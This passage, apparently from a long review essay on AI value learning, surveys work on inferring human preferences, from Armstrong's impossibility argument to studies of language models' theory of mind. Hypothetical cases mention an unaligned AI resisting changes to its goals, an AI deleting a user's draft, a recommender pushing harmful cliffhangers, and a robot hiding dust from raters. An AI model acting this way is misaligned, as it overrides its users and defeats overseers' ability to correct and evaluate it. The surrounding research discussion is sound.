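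The proposal therefore assumes that people's values are mostly related as means and ends, that the AI knows what each person believes about causes, and that it already has some correct values. De Font-Reaulx supports the first assumption with neuroscience that explains motivation by calculations of expected value. Even if the brain does such calculations, some values, such as loyalty to a losing football team, may not fit this means-end pattern. His confidence about Macron's cousin also depends on assuming that the cousin has ordinary basic values, but some people keep scorpions as pets, and the cousin could be one of them.

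He leaves open what an AI should do when the beliefs that connect a person's values are false. Suppose someone values smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health. The formula correctly gives smoking a positive value for that person as they are now, and a negative one if the AI substitutes accurate medical beliefs. Choosing between these answers means deciding whether to serve the person's present values or the ones they would have if better informed. This is the choice between X and Y that the critic put to Armstrong in 2018.

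## Learning interpretation from labelled examples

De Font-Reaulx's method can infer many of a person's values once it has a few correct ones. In machine learning, such a starting point usually comes from *labelled examples*, cases that somebody has already answered correctly. If a few labelled motives could teach an AI what people mean by a motive, extraction could begin without a value-learning method, and the bootstrapping objection would be much weaker.

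### Doorknobs and flooping

The commenter who gave the prison guard example made this case to Armstrong under *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*. Armstrong calls the commenter steve2152 in a follow-up post, *Dehumanisation errors*. The commenter argued that people learn the word "doorknob" without a special mental module for doorknobs. They hear it in perhaps ten situations, find the concept that was active in their minds each time, and attach the word to it. The commenter thought people could learn "motivation" the same way. One of the ten examples might be that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X.

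Aliens with the same ten examples and plenty of unlabelled information about humans could then learn the concept too. Their concept would overlap with ours outside borderline cases. They would need to model the world roughly as we do, but wouldn't need to share our motives or biases.

Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, even if the category has vague boundaries, while motives are interpretations that observers impose on agents.

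The commenter answered with an example that uses an invented word. On your first day in a factory, you follow an experienced worker who occasionally says that a machine is "flooping again" and hits it. You gradually learn that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, has a loose belt and has a gear out of place, though none of these signs is always there. In some cases, neither of you can say whether the machine is flooping. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from examples in the same way, then "wants to braid their hair" and "wants to be accepted", and eventually the general concept of wanting.

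The commenter saw no conflict with the impossibility proof, which is about fitting people to a mathematical model of an agent with a reward function. Humans fit that model badly anyway. The commenter's procedure builds a model that predicts people, then uses labels to mark out a loose category within that predictive model.

This answers the charge of circularity, since the newcomer can start learning about flooping without any theory of it. But Armstrong's worry still applies to what the newcomer has learned. The examples fit both "the machine has a certain fault" and "this worker would say the machine is flooping", which differ whenever the worker is wrong. An engineer could check whether the worker is right by taking the machine apart. For motives, the available checks are mostly more human judgments, and the labels fit both "wants to take a walk" and "seems to people to want a walk". To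 separate these, someone who knew better would have to supply correct labels for cases where observers were wrong.

In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong counts a judgement about a motive as wrong if it departs from what human theories of mind broadly agree on. On this view, a label that nearly everyone would endorse is correct by definition, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes would not count as one.

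Ten examples are also probably too few. Ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate concepts, so the learner's existing concepts have to rule out all the others. The commenter accepted that whether ten are enough depends on how the learner tends to generalise, and that this tendency matters less with more labels. With astronomically many labels, the AI could just look up the answer, but with ten, the argument works only if a good predictor of people already has something close to our concept of motivation. Armstrong had doubted this in the discussion of the hockey teams.

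### The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Armstrong's 2020 post on learning human preferences describes two possible outcomes of learning from labelled examples. In both, people label a few facts for an algorithm, such as that anchoring in a particular case is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. The algorithm generalises from these labels to its own categories of preferences, beliefs and biases.

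In the optimistic scenario, the algorithm's categories match ours and a few labels are enough. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong points out that anchoring, racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control have little in common. Some biases may be more like preferences than like other biases. An employer's racial bias, for example, looks much like a preference about whom to hire. An algorithm that had seen only anchoring labelled as a bias would be unlikely to classify the employer's behaviour as one.

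Armstrong had earlier described a small test of this ability in *Three anchorings*. Someone pays different prices for chocolates in situations that differ only by a number, an attitude or a taste. Armstrong considers the effect of the number clearly a bias, the effect of the attitude debatable and the effect of the taste clearly a preference. He thought that once AIs could tell such cases apart, researchers could start inferring human preferences from behaviour. The debatable case is a problem for labelling as well as for learning, because whoever labels it is deciding what counts as a preference.

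These two scenarios fit Armstrong's informal claim that preferences and theory of mind are either both easy to deduce or both hard. An AI with our theory of mind could apply it to people's behaviour to find their preferences, and an AI that knew many people's preferences could compare them with their behaviour to learn what mistakes people make. In the optimistic scenario, a few labels would therefore provide both. Extraction would be no easier than value learning, but neither would be very hard.

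### Comparing actions with approval

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested a way to use fewer labels. An AI can observe what people do and ask which actions they approve of. A person's preferences and beliefs are presumably the same in both cases, but some biases affect actions more than approval. For instance, people discount the future more heavily in what they do than in what they say they want. Where people's actions conflict with what they approve of, the AI could attribute the difference to bias.

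Suppose a man offers £12 for a bottle of wine at an auction, but says the next day that he would approve of paying £9. (The numbers are invented.) With V for what the wine is worth to him, the AI has two equations:

V + bias in acting = 12, and V + bias in approving = 9.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the biases differ by £3, but doesn't give V. The wine is worth £9 to him if his approval is unbiased, £12 if his offer is unbiased, and £7 if his offer is biased by £5 and his approval by £2. Any bias that affects both equally cancels out in the subtraction.

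Martin acknowledged much of this. He described approval as less biased "or at least differently" biased, and expected that designers would still need labels and explicit information about what counts as a bias. They might need far less of it, he said, but how much less was an empirical question. He thought the method could help even in the pessimistic scenario because racial bias, for example, affects people's actions and their approval differently. However, people sometimes approve of what they think they ought to want. Someone who approves of going to the gym every morning but never goes may be weak-willed, or may dislike the gym.

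### Which labels to collect

Machine learning is *supervised* when every example has a label, *unsupervised* when none does, and *semi-supervised* when some do. Gorman and Armstrong argue that learning human values must be "at least semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labels. Some of these labels would come from theory of mind. Others would cover how to settle conflicts within a person's preferences, for example by putting moral values above tastes, or how to extend preferences to new situations.

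They consider a complete list far too complex to write by hand. Programmers would instead try some assumptions, see what the AI did, and revise them. This is a practical form of bootstrapping, in which programmers use their own judgement to correct the assumptions. If the AI becomes powerful before they finish, while it is still unaligned, it may resist further changes to its goals. The 2018 thread did not discuss this danger.

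Gorman and Armstrong therefore ask which facts about people are safest for an AI to know. They simulated a recommendation system that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to preferences, such as its genre, and five to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes a video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

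where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the tricks that work on that user. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. Two invented videos show how the system's interests can diverge from the user's:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of finishing | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
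| Good documentary | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | 5 |
| Cliffhanger | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% | −10 |

A system that has all these numbers will recommend the cliffhanger. In the simulation, systems with full information about 150 users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, with an average value of around −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but with an average value of about +3. Among systems built to maximise finished videos, one that started with only the user's preferences did the least harm, but it did more harm as it learned the user's irrationalities.

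In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong concluded that an AI should learn labelled preferences rather than labelled biases. This is nearly the opposite of Christiano's emphasis on the mistake model. The result is a good reason for caution with systems whose goals differ from their users'. But the researchers decided in advance which five features were preferences, so the simulation doesn't show how to obtain such labels from people.

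### Learning planners from known rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and two colleagues at Berkeley tested whether an AI could learn people's biases from examples, without anyone specifying the biases beforehand. They give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An AI that assumes people make only random errors can't tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An AI that attributes the delay to short-sightedness may conclude that he enjoys late nights of writing. It might then delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

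The demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One kind planned perfectly, and the other five were biased. Two overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each of the six kinds had a version with random noise and a version without, making twelve demonstrators.

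The researchers used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because the theorem rules out learning both the planner and the rewards from behaviour alone, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. They then added one of two further assumptions:

- *Known rewards.* The network saw 7,000 of the demonstrator's policies together with the rewards behind them, and learned how the demonstrator planned. It then worked backwards from another 1,000 policies to their unknown rewards.
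- *Near-optimality.* The network first learned to plan like a perfect agent. It then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together until they fitted 8,000 policies, with no rewards supplied.

The researchers scored each method by letting an agent plan with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it obtained. The table compares these methods with two that assumed a fixed planner and one that learned a planner without either of the further assumptions. Each middle column averages the published results for six demonstrators.

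| Method | No random noise | Random noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume better actions are more likely | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows that the impossibility theorem's problem arises in an ordinary learning algorithm. That method also predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Christiano had warned that predictive accuracy can't select the right mistake model, and here the most accurate predictor recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted. Its score was the same for all twelve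 demonstrators, which suggests the rewards it inferred hardly depended on their behaviour. That would fit the indifferent planner, though Shah and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

The crude assumption that the demonstrator plans fairly well helped nearly as much as 7,000 known rewards. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to start from rough assumptions and improve them, but the assumption was true of the simulated agents. It would be less useful for interpreting the chess player's trap, and misleading for someone who is consistently bad at getting what they want.

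The researchers knew what each simulated agent wanted because they had generated the rewards themselves and calculated the agent's behaviour from them. For real people, somebody would have to judge what the person wanted in each labelled task. Shah and colleagues justify assuming that some rewards are known by saying that we have strong prior beliefs about what people are trying to do. Those beliefs are interpretive assumptions, so the critic could say that the method requires some of what Armstrong wanted to extract.

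It requires them only in easy cases, though, such as a chess tournament, where hardly anyone doubts that the players want to win. An AI could learn from tournaments how people plan, and use that to interpret them where their aims are less clear. The weak point is the assumption that people plan the same way in both settings, which the researchers call a strong assumption. People may have different biases in different tasks, so their mistakes in chess may reveal little about how they choose a career.

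Learning the planner also reduced accuracy, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation, the result for the perfect demonstrator rose from 87% to 98%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, and that for the foreseeable future designers would need to combine data with knowledge of particular human biases. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the same exact calculation obtained only 9% when the otherwise perfect demonstrator was noisy, while the planner learned from known rewards obtained 91%.

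### How errors in the model carry over

No model of a person will be exactly right, however it was learned. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferred rewards.

Their first answer was no. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal, they could construct a person who differs from the assumed model as little as they liked, but whose reward function the AI would infer with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They did this by giving the person a strange habit at exactly the actions in the data. For example, a driver with one unusual reward function might be overwhelmingly drawn to pressing the pedal 37.12% of the way down. Someone who knew of the habit would treat that action as nearly conclusive evidence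 for that reward function, but the AI treats it as an ordinary press of the pedal. The model is still almost perfect overall because the habit covers such a tiny range of actions.

Hong and colleagues thought such people were unlikely to exist, and found a condition that excludes them. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. The formal version is called *strong log-concavity*, and it has a strength c. When both the person and the model satisfy it,

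expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model.

The model's error is the average difference between predicted and actual behaviour across the situations the person encounters, measured by KL divergence. Halving this error halves the upper limit on the reward error. The condition is plausible but does not always hold. For example, it fails in a simple navigation problem.

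For short-sightedness, they also limit how large the model error can be. The limit is proportional to

|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where γ* is how much the person values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and γ̃ is the model's estimate of it. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the expression equals 5. If they are 0.98 and 0.99, it equals 50, although the estimate is ten times closer. The guarantee is therefore weakest for patient people, whose choices depend on rewards far in the future.

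In simulated mazes and in the game Lunar Lander, the reward error grew steadily with the model error. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, then blended it in varying proportions with a model of near-perfect play. The more the blend resembled the real players, the more accurately the AI inferred where they were trying to land.

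This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's later finding that a slightly wrong discount rate can ruin the inference, because the two papers differ in what the AI already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, and in their experiments only one number was unknown, either the value of a goal or the location of a landing pad. Potential shaping can't distort a reward function whose form the AI already knows. Small errors are therefore tolerable once somebody has supplied that form, but supplying it for human values would mean making a very large normative assumption.

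A bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants, provided the model describes the bias correctly. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan give the example of a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person backs away whatever the rewards are, so an observer can't learn which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to an observer who knows about the optimism.

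### Labellers who are mistaken or disagree

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the labels were true by construction. Labels from people contain mistakes, and many of these are systematic. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning, from his list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, that an AI that learns perfectly from human ratings also learns the raters' predictable errors.

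One response is to model the labellers' beliefs. People who evaluate an AI on complex tasks may have false beliefs about what it did, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using a model of those beliefs to interpret their evaluations. Suppose a woman gives a cleaning robot top marks because the floor looks clean, and she doesn't know that it swept the dust under the rug. An AI that assumes she saw everything may conclude that she likes dust under her rug, while one that models her beliefs will conclude that she likes a clean floor.

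This is an improvement, but it brings back the problem of Alice's last hand. The same ratings could come from a woman who cares about having a clean floor and believes she has one, or from a woman who knows about the dust and doesn't mind it. So the model of her beliefs needs evidence besides her ratings, such as where she was standing.

Another difficulty is that labels usually come from many people, whose values differ. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), existing methods in effect assume that everyone has the same values, which substantially biases their estimates of the population's average utility.

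Treating different people's choices as one person's can reverse the inferred preference. In an invented example, nine people in ten prefer option A to option B by 1 unit, and the tenth prefers B by 20 units. On average, B is better by 1.1 units. Each person chooses with the usual random noise, so the first group picks A 73% of the time and the tenth person almost never does. A therefore accounts for about 66% of all choices. A learner that attributes these choices to one typical person will infer that A is better by about 0.65 units. Every label was sincere and the planner was right for each individual, but the learner wrongly assumed that they all wanted the same thing.

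Interpretive assumptions vary between people too, so a learner that pools different observers' labels faces the same risk.

### Changing people to fit the model

Researchers can also reduce the mismatch by getting people to express their preferences in the way an algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system infers a reward function from people's choices between examples of behaviour.

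Volunteers in the study compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. People might judge a route in at least two ways. One is by its *partial return*, the number of points scored along the route. Another is by its *regret*, which here means how far the route falls short of the best possible play.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 44. One route goes three moves straight towards it and scores −3. The other goes three moves the wrong way, collects two coins and scores −1, but leaves the vehicle nine moves away and limits its total to 40. The second route has the better partial return, but it has a regret of 4, while the first has a regret of 0. If someone judges by regret and picks the first route, an algorithm that assumes they judged by partial return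 will infer that coins have zero or negative value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each rule by showing the relevant number beside each route, teaching them to calculate it, or just changing the question. To encourage partial return, for instance, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
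|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The rewards that the algorithm inferred usually became more accurate as well. The one clear exception involved people who had learned to judge by partial return. They followed the rule closely in the same game, but the algorithm did comparatively badly with their answers. The researchers attribute this to identifiability, since answers that follow the assumed rule can still fit several reward functions. So an AI could know exactly how Carol turns her judgements into statements and still be unable to work out all of her judgements.

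The effect of changing the question was also hard to control. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question was meant to encourage a third rule, based on how a route changes the expected score, but it moved people significantly towards regret instead.

The researchers wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could measure their success because they had taught everyone the point values beforehand. A designer working with real values wouldn't know them in advance, and so couldn't easily tell whether a new question had made someone's answers clearer or changed what they cared about. Sotala and Armstrong disagreed about this in the case of the survey on foreign journalists. People may also change their answers on their own initiative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew they were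 training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

If training works, it gives designers part of what Armstrong wanted from extraction, a known link between what people want and what they say. But the designers would have created that link by teaching it to people, so it would not reveal the assumptions those people use to interpret one another. It would also help only with people who had taken the training.

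## Language models trained on what people say about each other

In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a summary of his 2019 agenda, Armstrong predicted that human theory of mind would be very hard to implant in an AI, and that somebody would have to do it deliberately. He appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people use without effort are often the hardest to program. People interpret each other instinctively but can't easily explain how.

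A commenter thought this was the weakest part of the summary. The commenter argued that the methods that work best for recognising pictures of cats also work for many other things, and that programs customised for cats tend to do worse, yet the summary's reasoning would imply that computers need a special method for cats. The reply was that such general methods might work for theory of mind if somebody trained them on the right data, but that human preferences would still be underdefined.

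Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since provided a test of the prediction. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Novels, court reports, advice columns and gossip are full of attributions, so a model that predicts them well must capture some of the ways people explain each other. Pre-training has no step that infers anyone's values from their behaviour, and nobody tells the model which attributions are right. But developers usually then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, so a finished chatbot has also learned directly from human preferences.

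A language model trained on what people say about each other might predict what people would say about Alice, be right about what she wants, or help her get it. It could do the first without doing either of the others. Most of the evidence about language models concerns the first.

### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a story about a boy called Maxi. While he is away, somebody moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. Children who understand that Maxi doesn't know this will say he thinks the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard.

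Language models have passed many tests of this kind. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 answered 93% of his false-belief tasks correctly, about as many as a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation for which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 did only about as well as six-year-olds on these tasks, even though it is a stronger model than GPT-3.5. The age group a model matches therefore depends a good deal on the test.

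Tomer Ullman showed how fragile the early successes were. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent so that she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but failed many of the altered ones, which suggests that it was relying on familiar features of the story rather than on what the character knew. An AI that interpreted people this way would do worst with unusual people and situations, where it most needs to be right.

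*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) finds the same pattern across earlier research. Models respond to what a character knows, but less reliably than people, and small changes in wording can make them fail. Much of that research covered only a few closed-source models, so it is hard to tell whether the statistics of language are enough to produce this ability.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models that developers had trained to reason before answering. These models were consistently more robust to altered stories and differently worded prompts. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the correct solution, and doubt that they have acquired a fundamentally new kind of reasoning about minds. Either way, the failures Ullman found are no longer good evidence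 about the best models.

### Using a model of somebody else

Researchers distinguish *literal* theory of mind (predicting someone's mental state in words) from *functional* theory of mind (acting on that prediction). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models with the first ability don't always have the second. For example, a model might correctly say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, but then go to meet him at the green one.

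Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested the functional kind with two games. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The language models and 67 people played the employee against a program that adapted to their choices, so they earned more if they anticipated its moves. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from people's, while most of the older models earned less. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead, and did better than the human players.

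The researchers also asked some of the older models to predict the employer's move before each choice. All three models that played both with and without this step earned more with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rose from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were significantly worse than a coin toss. Better play is therefore not enough to show that a model understands its opponent.

As in the brain-scanning study that used CHASE, the rules of these games already establish what the opponent wants.

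### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) came closer to value learning in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They compared how models predict people's choices with how models infer preferences from those choices. They ran the experiments in 2024 on five models that were current at the time.

The prediction task used 9,831 choices between gambles. At least 15 people had faced each choice, so the researchers knew how often people picked each option. People often depart from perfect rationality, which here means always picking the option with the highest expected value. For example, a perfectly rational player would take a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $40, because the gamble is worth $50 on average.

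The inference task came from a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of items, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked item X. The items were candies in one version and electric shocks in the other.

Bayes' rule shows why the two versions differ. As a made-up example, suppose each candy is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the person, and each shock −1 or −3. Suppose also that the person chooses with the usual random noise, picking a group with probability proportional to exp(its total value). The table gives the probability that X has the higher of its two possible values, which is 50% before the observer sees any choice.

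| What the person chose | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| X instead of A | 69% | 69% |
| X instead of A and B together | 78% | 57% |

Giving up two candies to get X is a stronger sign of liking X than giving up one. Accepting shock X to avoid two other shocks is a weaker sign, since almost anyone would rather have one shock than two.

The next table shows the correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

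| Model | Predictions and people's actual choices | Predictions and highest expected value | Inferences and people's inferences: candies | Inferences and people's inferences: shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

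The models predicted that people would be much more rational than they are. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen. The stronger models inferred preferences more like people do, but predicted choices hardly better than Llama-3-70B.

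People also assume that others are more rational than they are. Jern and colleagues found that participants' inferences about candies matched those of an almost perfectly rational observer, with a correlation of 0.98. The models seem to have acquired the same mistaken assumption. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because writers and editors remove mistakes from text before publishing it.

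The models may share some of people's shortcuts as well as their logic. With the shocks, people departed further from the rational ranking, and GPT-4o's inferences were closer to people's (0.87) than to those of either rational theory (0.68 and 0.74). This is some evidence against the view that the models use good reasoning to work out the rational ranking, and match people only because people's rankings are nearly rational.

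These results count against the claim that extraction is circular. The models learned to make one kind of attribution much as people do, without being given a value-learning algorithm. Their later training on human ratings may have contributed, since the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the earlier training. The experiment also compares average rankings, so it doesn't show how much individual observers agree.

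But what the models learned is partly false. Suppose a woman takes the $40. An AI that assumes she is rational will infer that $100 is worth less than twice as much to her as $40. She may value money that way, or she may have misjudged the odds, and the AI can't tell which because its model of people doesn't include that error. Armstrong's method worked as intended here, but it would have given the AI a biased view of her.

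Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so we don't know whether the models exaggerate human rationality more than human observers do. They cite earlier work by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others are.

### Newer models and harder cases

More recent studies mostly test what models choose for themselves. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning before answering pushes models' own choices towards the highest expected value. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Neither result shows how these models would interpret somebody else, because a model that avoids a bias such as anchoring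 may still predict it in people.

A model's own choices matter more if designers want to use it as a stand-in for a human mind, as the simulation account of mindreading might suggest. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between standard and premium products and presented each purchase either as a treat or as a practical matter. According to the economic theory they were testing, people value an option at

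a × quality − b × price,

and thinking of a purchase as a treat increases a relative to b. Suppose a premium jam is 4 points better than the standard one and costs 3 more. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the premium jam comes out 1 point behind. If a treat swaps the two weights, it comes out 2.5 points ahead. But a shopper could also keep her weights and simply add 2 points to anything premium when she is treating herself. The premium jam would then be 1 point ahead, so she would make the same choice for a different reason.

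Every model shifted towards premium products when the purchase was a treat, as people do. Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and qualities slightly to measure how much weight the models gave each. In the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed the change in both weights that the theory predicts. If the theory is right about people, models can make the same choices as people without arriving at them in the same way.

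The models' inferences about other people can go wrong too. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with two imaginary currencies, in which people had chosen "28 Tenits over 26 Tanas". ChatGPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, but they may just have wanted the larger number. The choice suggests only that a Tana isn't worth more than about 1.08 Tenits to them.

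*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately on predicting people's behaviour and inferring their traits. The traits were age and scores on personality questionnaires, so even this broad test didn't ask models to infer what people wanted from what they did. General-purpose models tended to predict the average response well but underestimate how much people differ. An AI with this tendency would assume too readily that a stranger wants what most people want.

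### Adding the assumptions by hand

Some researchers combine a language model with inverse planning instead of relying on the assumptions the model has absorbed. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a puzzle like the one with the food trucks, where an agent's movements suggest that it wants Japanese food although the Japanese restaurant is closed. A language model prompted in four different ways put only 10–29% of the probability on the three best-fitting answers. The combined system inferred the preference successfully.

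*AutoToM* (2025) supplies an interpretive assumption in plain English. It instructs a language model to assume that people act according to their beliefs and that any other action is very unlikely. If someone's goal is to hinder others, however, the model is to treat an action as likely only if it differs from that person's belief. This exception is crude, since a person who wants to hinder you still acts on her beliefs about what will hinder you. But the designers could write both rules from their own knowledge of people, much as Lewis wrote his platitudes, without extracting them from anyone.

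Designers could also try to avoid depending on any one set of assumptions. Another commenter under *Ultra-simplified research agenda* suggested inferring a person's preferences under several theories of mind and trusting the preferences that stay the same under all of them. Several language models could provide those theories, but they have probably learned from much the same text, so they may agree because they share an error, such as assuming that people are rational. If designers allowed every possible theory of mind, no preferences would stay the same, because every reward function fits a person's behaviour under some planner.

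### Training on choices

A model can learn to predict irrational choices if its developers train it on them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychological experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts what participants in such experiments will do.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about how to interpret this success. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and, according to the paper, treat its ability to reproduce behaviour as a sign that it works somewhat as human minds do. The results on premium jam are a reason to doubt that inference, since those models' choices moved as people's do but the weights behind them usually didn't.

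Even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly, the difficulty for value learning would remain, because it would still have learned only people's policies. It could predict that the chess player will lose her queen, but not whether she wants to. A value learner also has to serve individuals, and Huang and colleagues found that models trained on behavioural data often predict individuals less well than general-purpose models do, although they better capture the variety of human responses.

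Centaur could still be useful alongside a model trained on text. If Centaur predicts that most people will take the $40, and the other model predicts that they will gamble, the disagreement shows where people depart from what others expect of them. A designer might treat all such departures as mistakes. That would be a normative assumption, and it would be wrong about anyone who takes the $40 because they dislike risk.

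### Reading attributions inside a model

Armstrong hoped to learn more than behaviour reveals by looking inside people's heads. Looking inside a language model is far easier, because its developers can read and change every number in it. In a discussion about values and GPT-4, one commenter argued that AIs are white boxes for this reason. Another answered that access to a model's internals doesn't mean understanding them. In Armstrong's terms, developers have complete white-box knowledge but lack most of the labels that would turn it into structured white-box knowledge.

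Researchers have found some of the labels. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which experimenters gave two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, stories about false beliefs and trained *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a particular piece of information in a model's internal activity. In a story like Maxi's, the probes could separately detect where Maxi thinks the chocolate is and where the reader knows it is. This is encouraging, given the critic's worry that an AI might confuse a person's own mental states with that person's model of someone else, though the experiment studied language models rather than brains.

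The experimenters also pushed the models' internal activity in the directions that the probes had found, and this changed how well the models did on theory-of-mind tasks. This is stronger evidence than most brain recordings provide, because it shows that the activity affects the answers rather than merely accompanying them. The representations of belief were better in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, so pre-training may not fully explain them.

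To train a probe for Maxi's belief, somebody must first label many stories with what each character believes. The experimenters could do this because the stories leave no doubt about those beliefs. They could probably train a probe for desires in the same way, using stories that state what the characters want, and then apply it to a story about Alice's last hand that doesn't state what she wants. The probe might show that the model represents her as wanting the money, but it would not show whether she does.

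That would be a good result for the original proposal, however, because Armstrong wanted to know how people interpret each other, and a probe of this kind would show how a model that learned from people interprets Alice. Researchers could change one detail of the story at a time and watch how the attribution changed, which is much harder to do with a brain. They would then have to show that people interpret her the same way and for the same reasons.

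### The dispute over GPT-4's judgement

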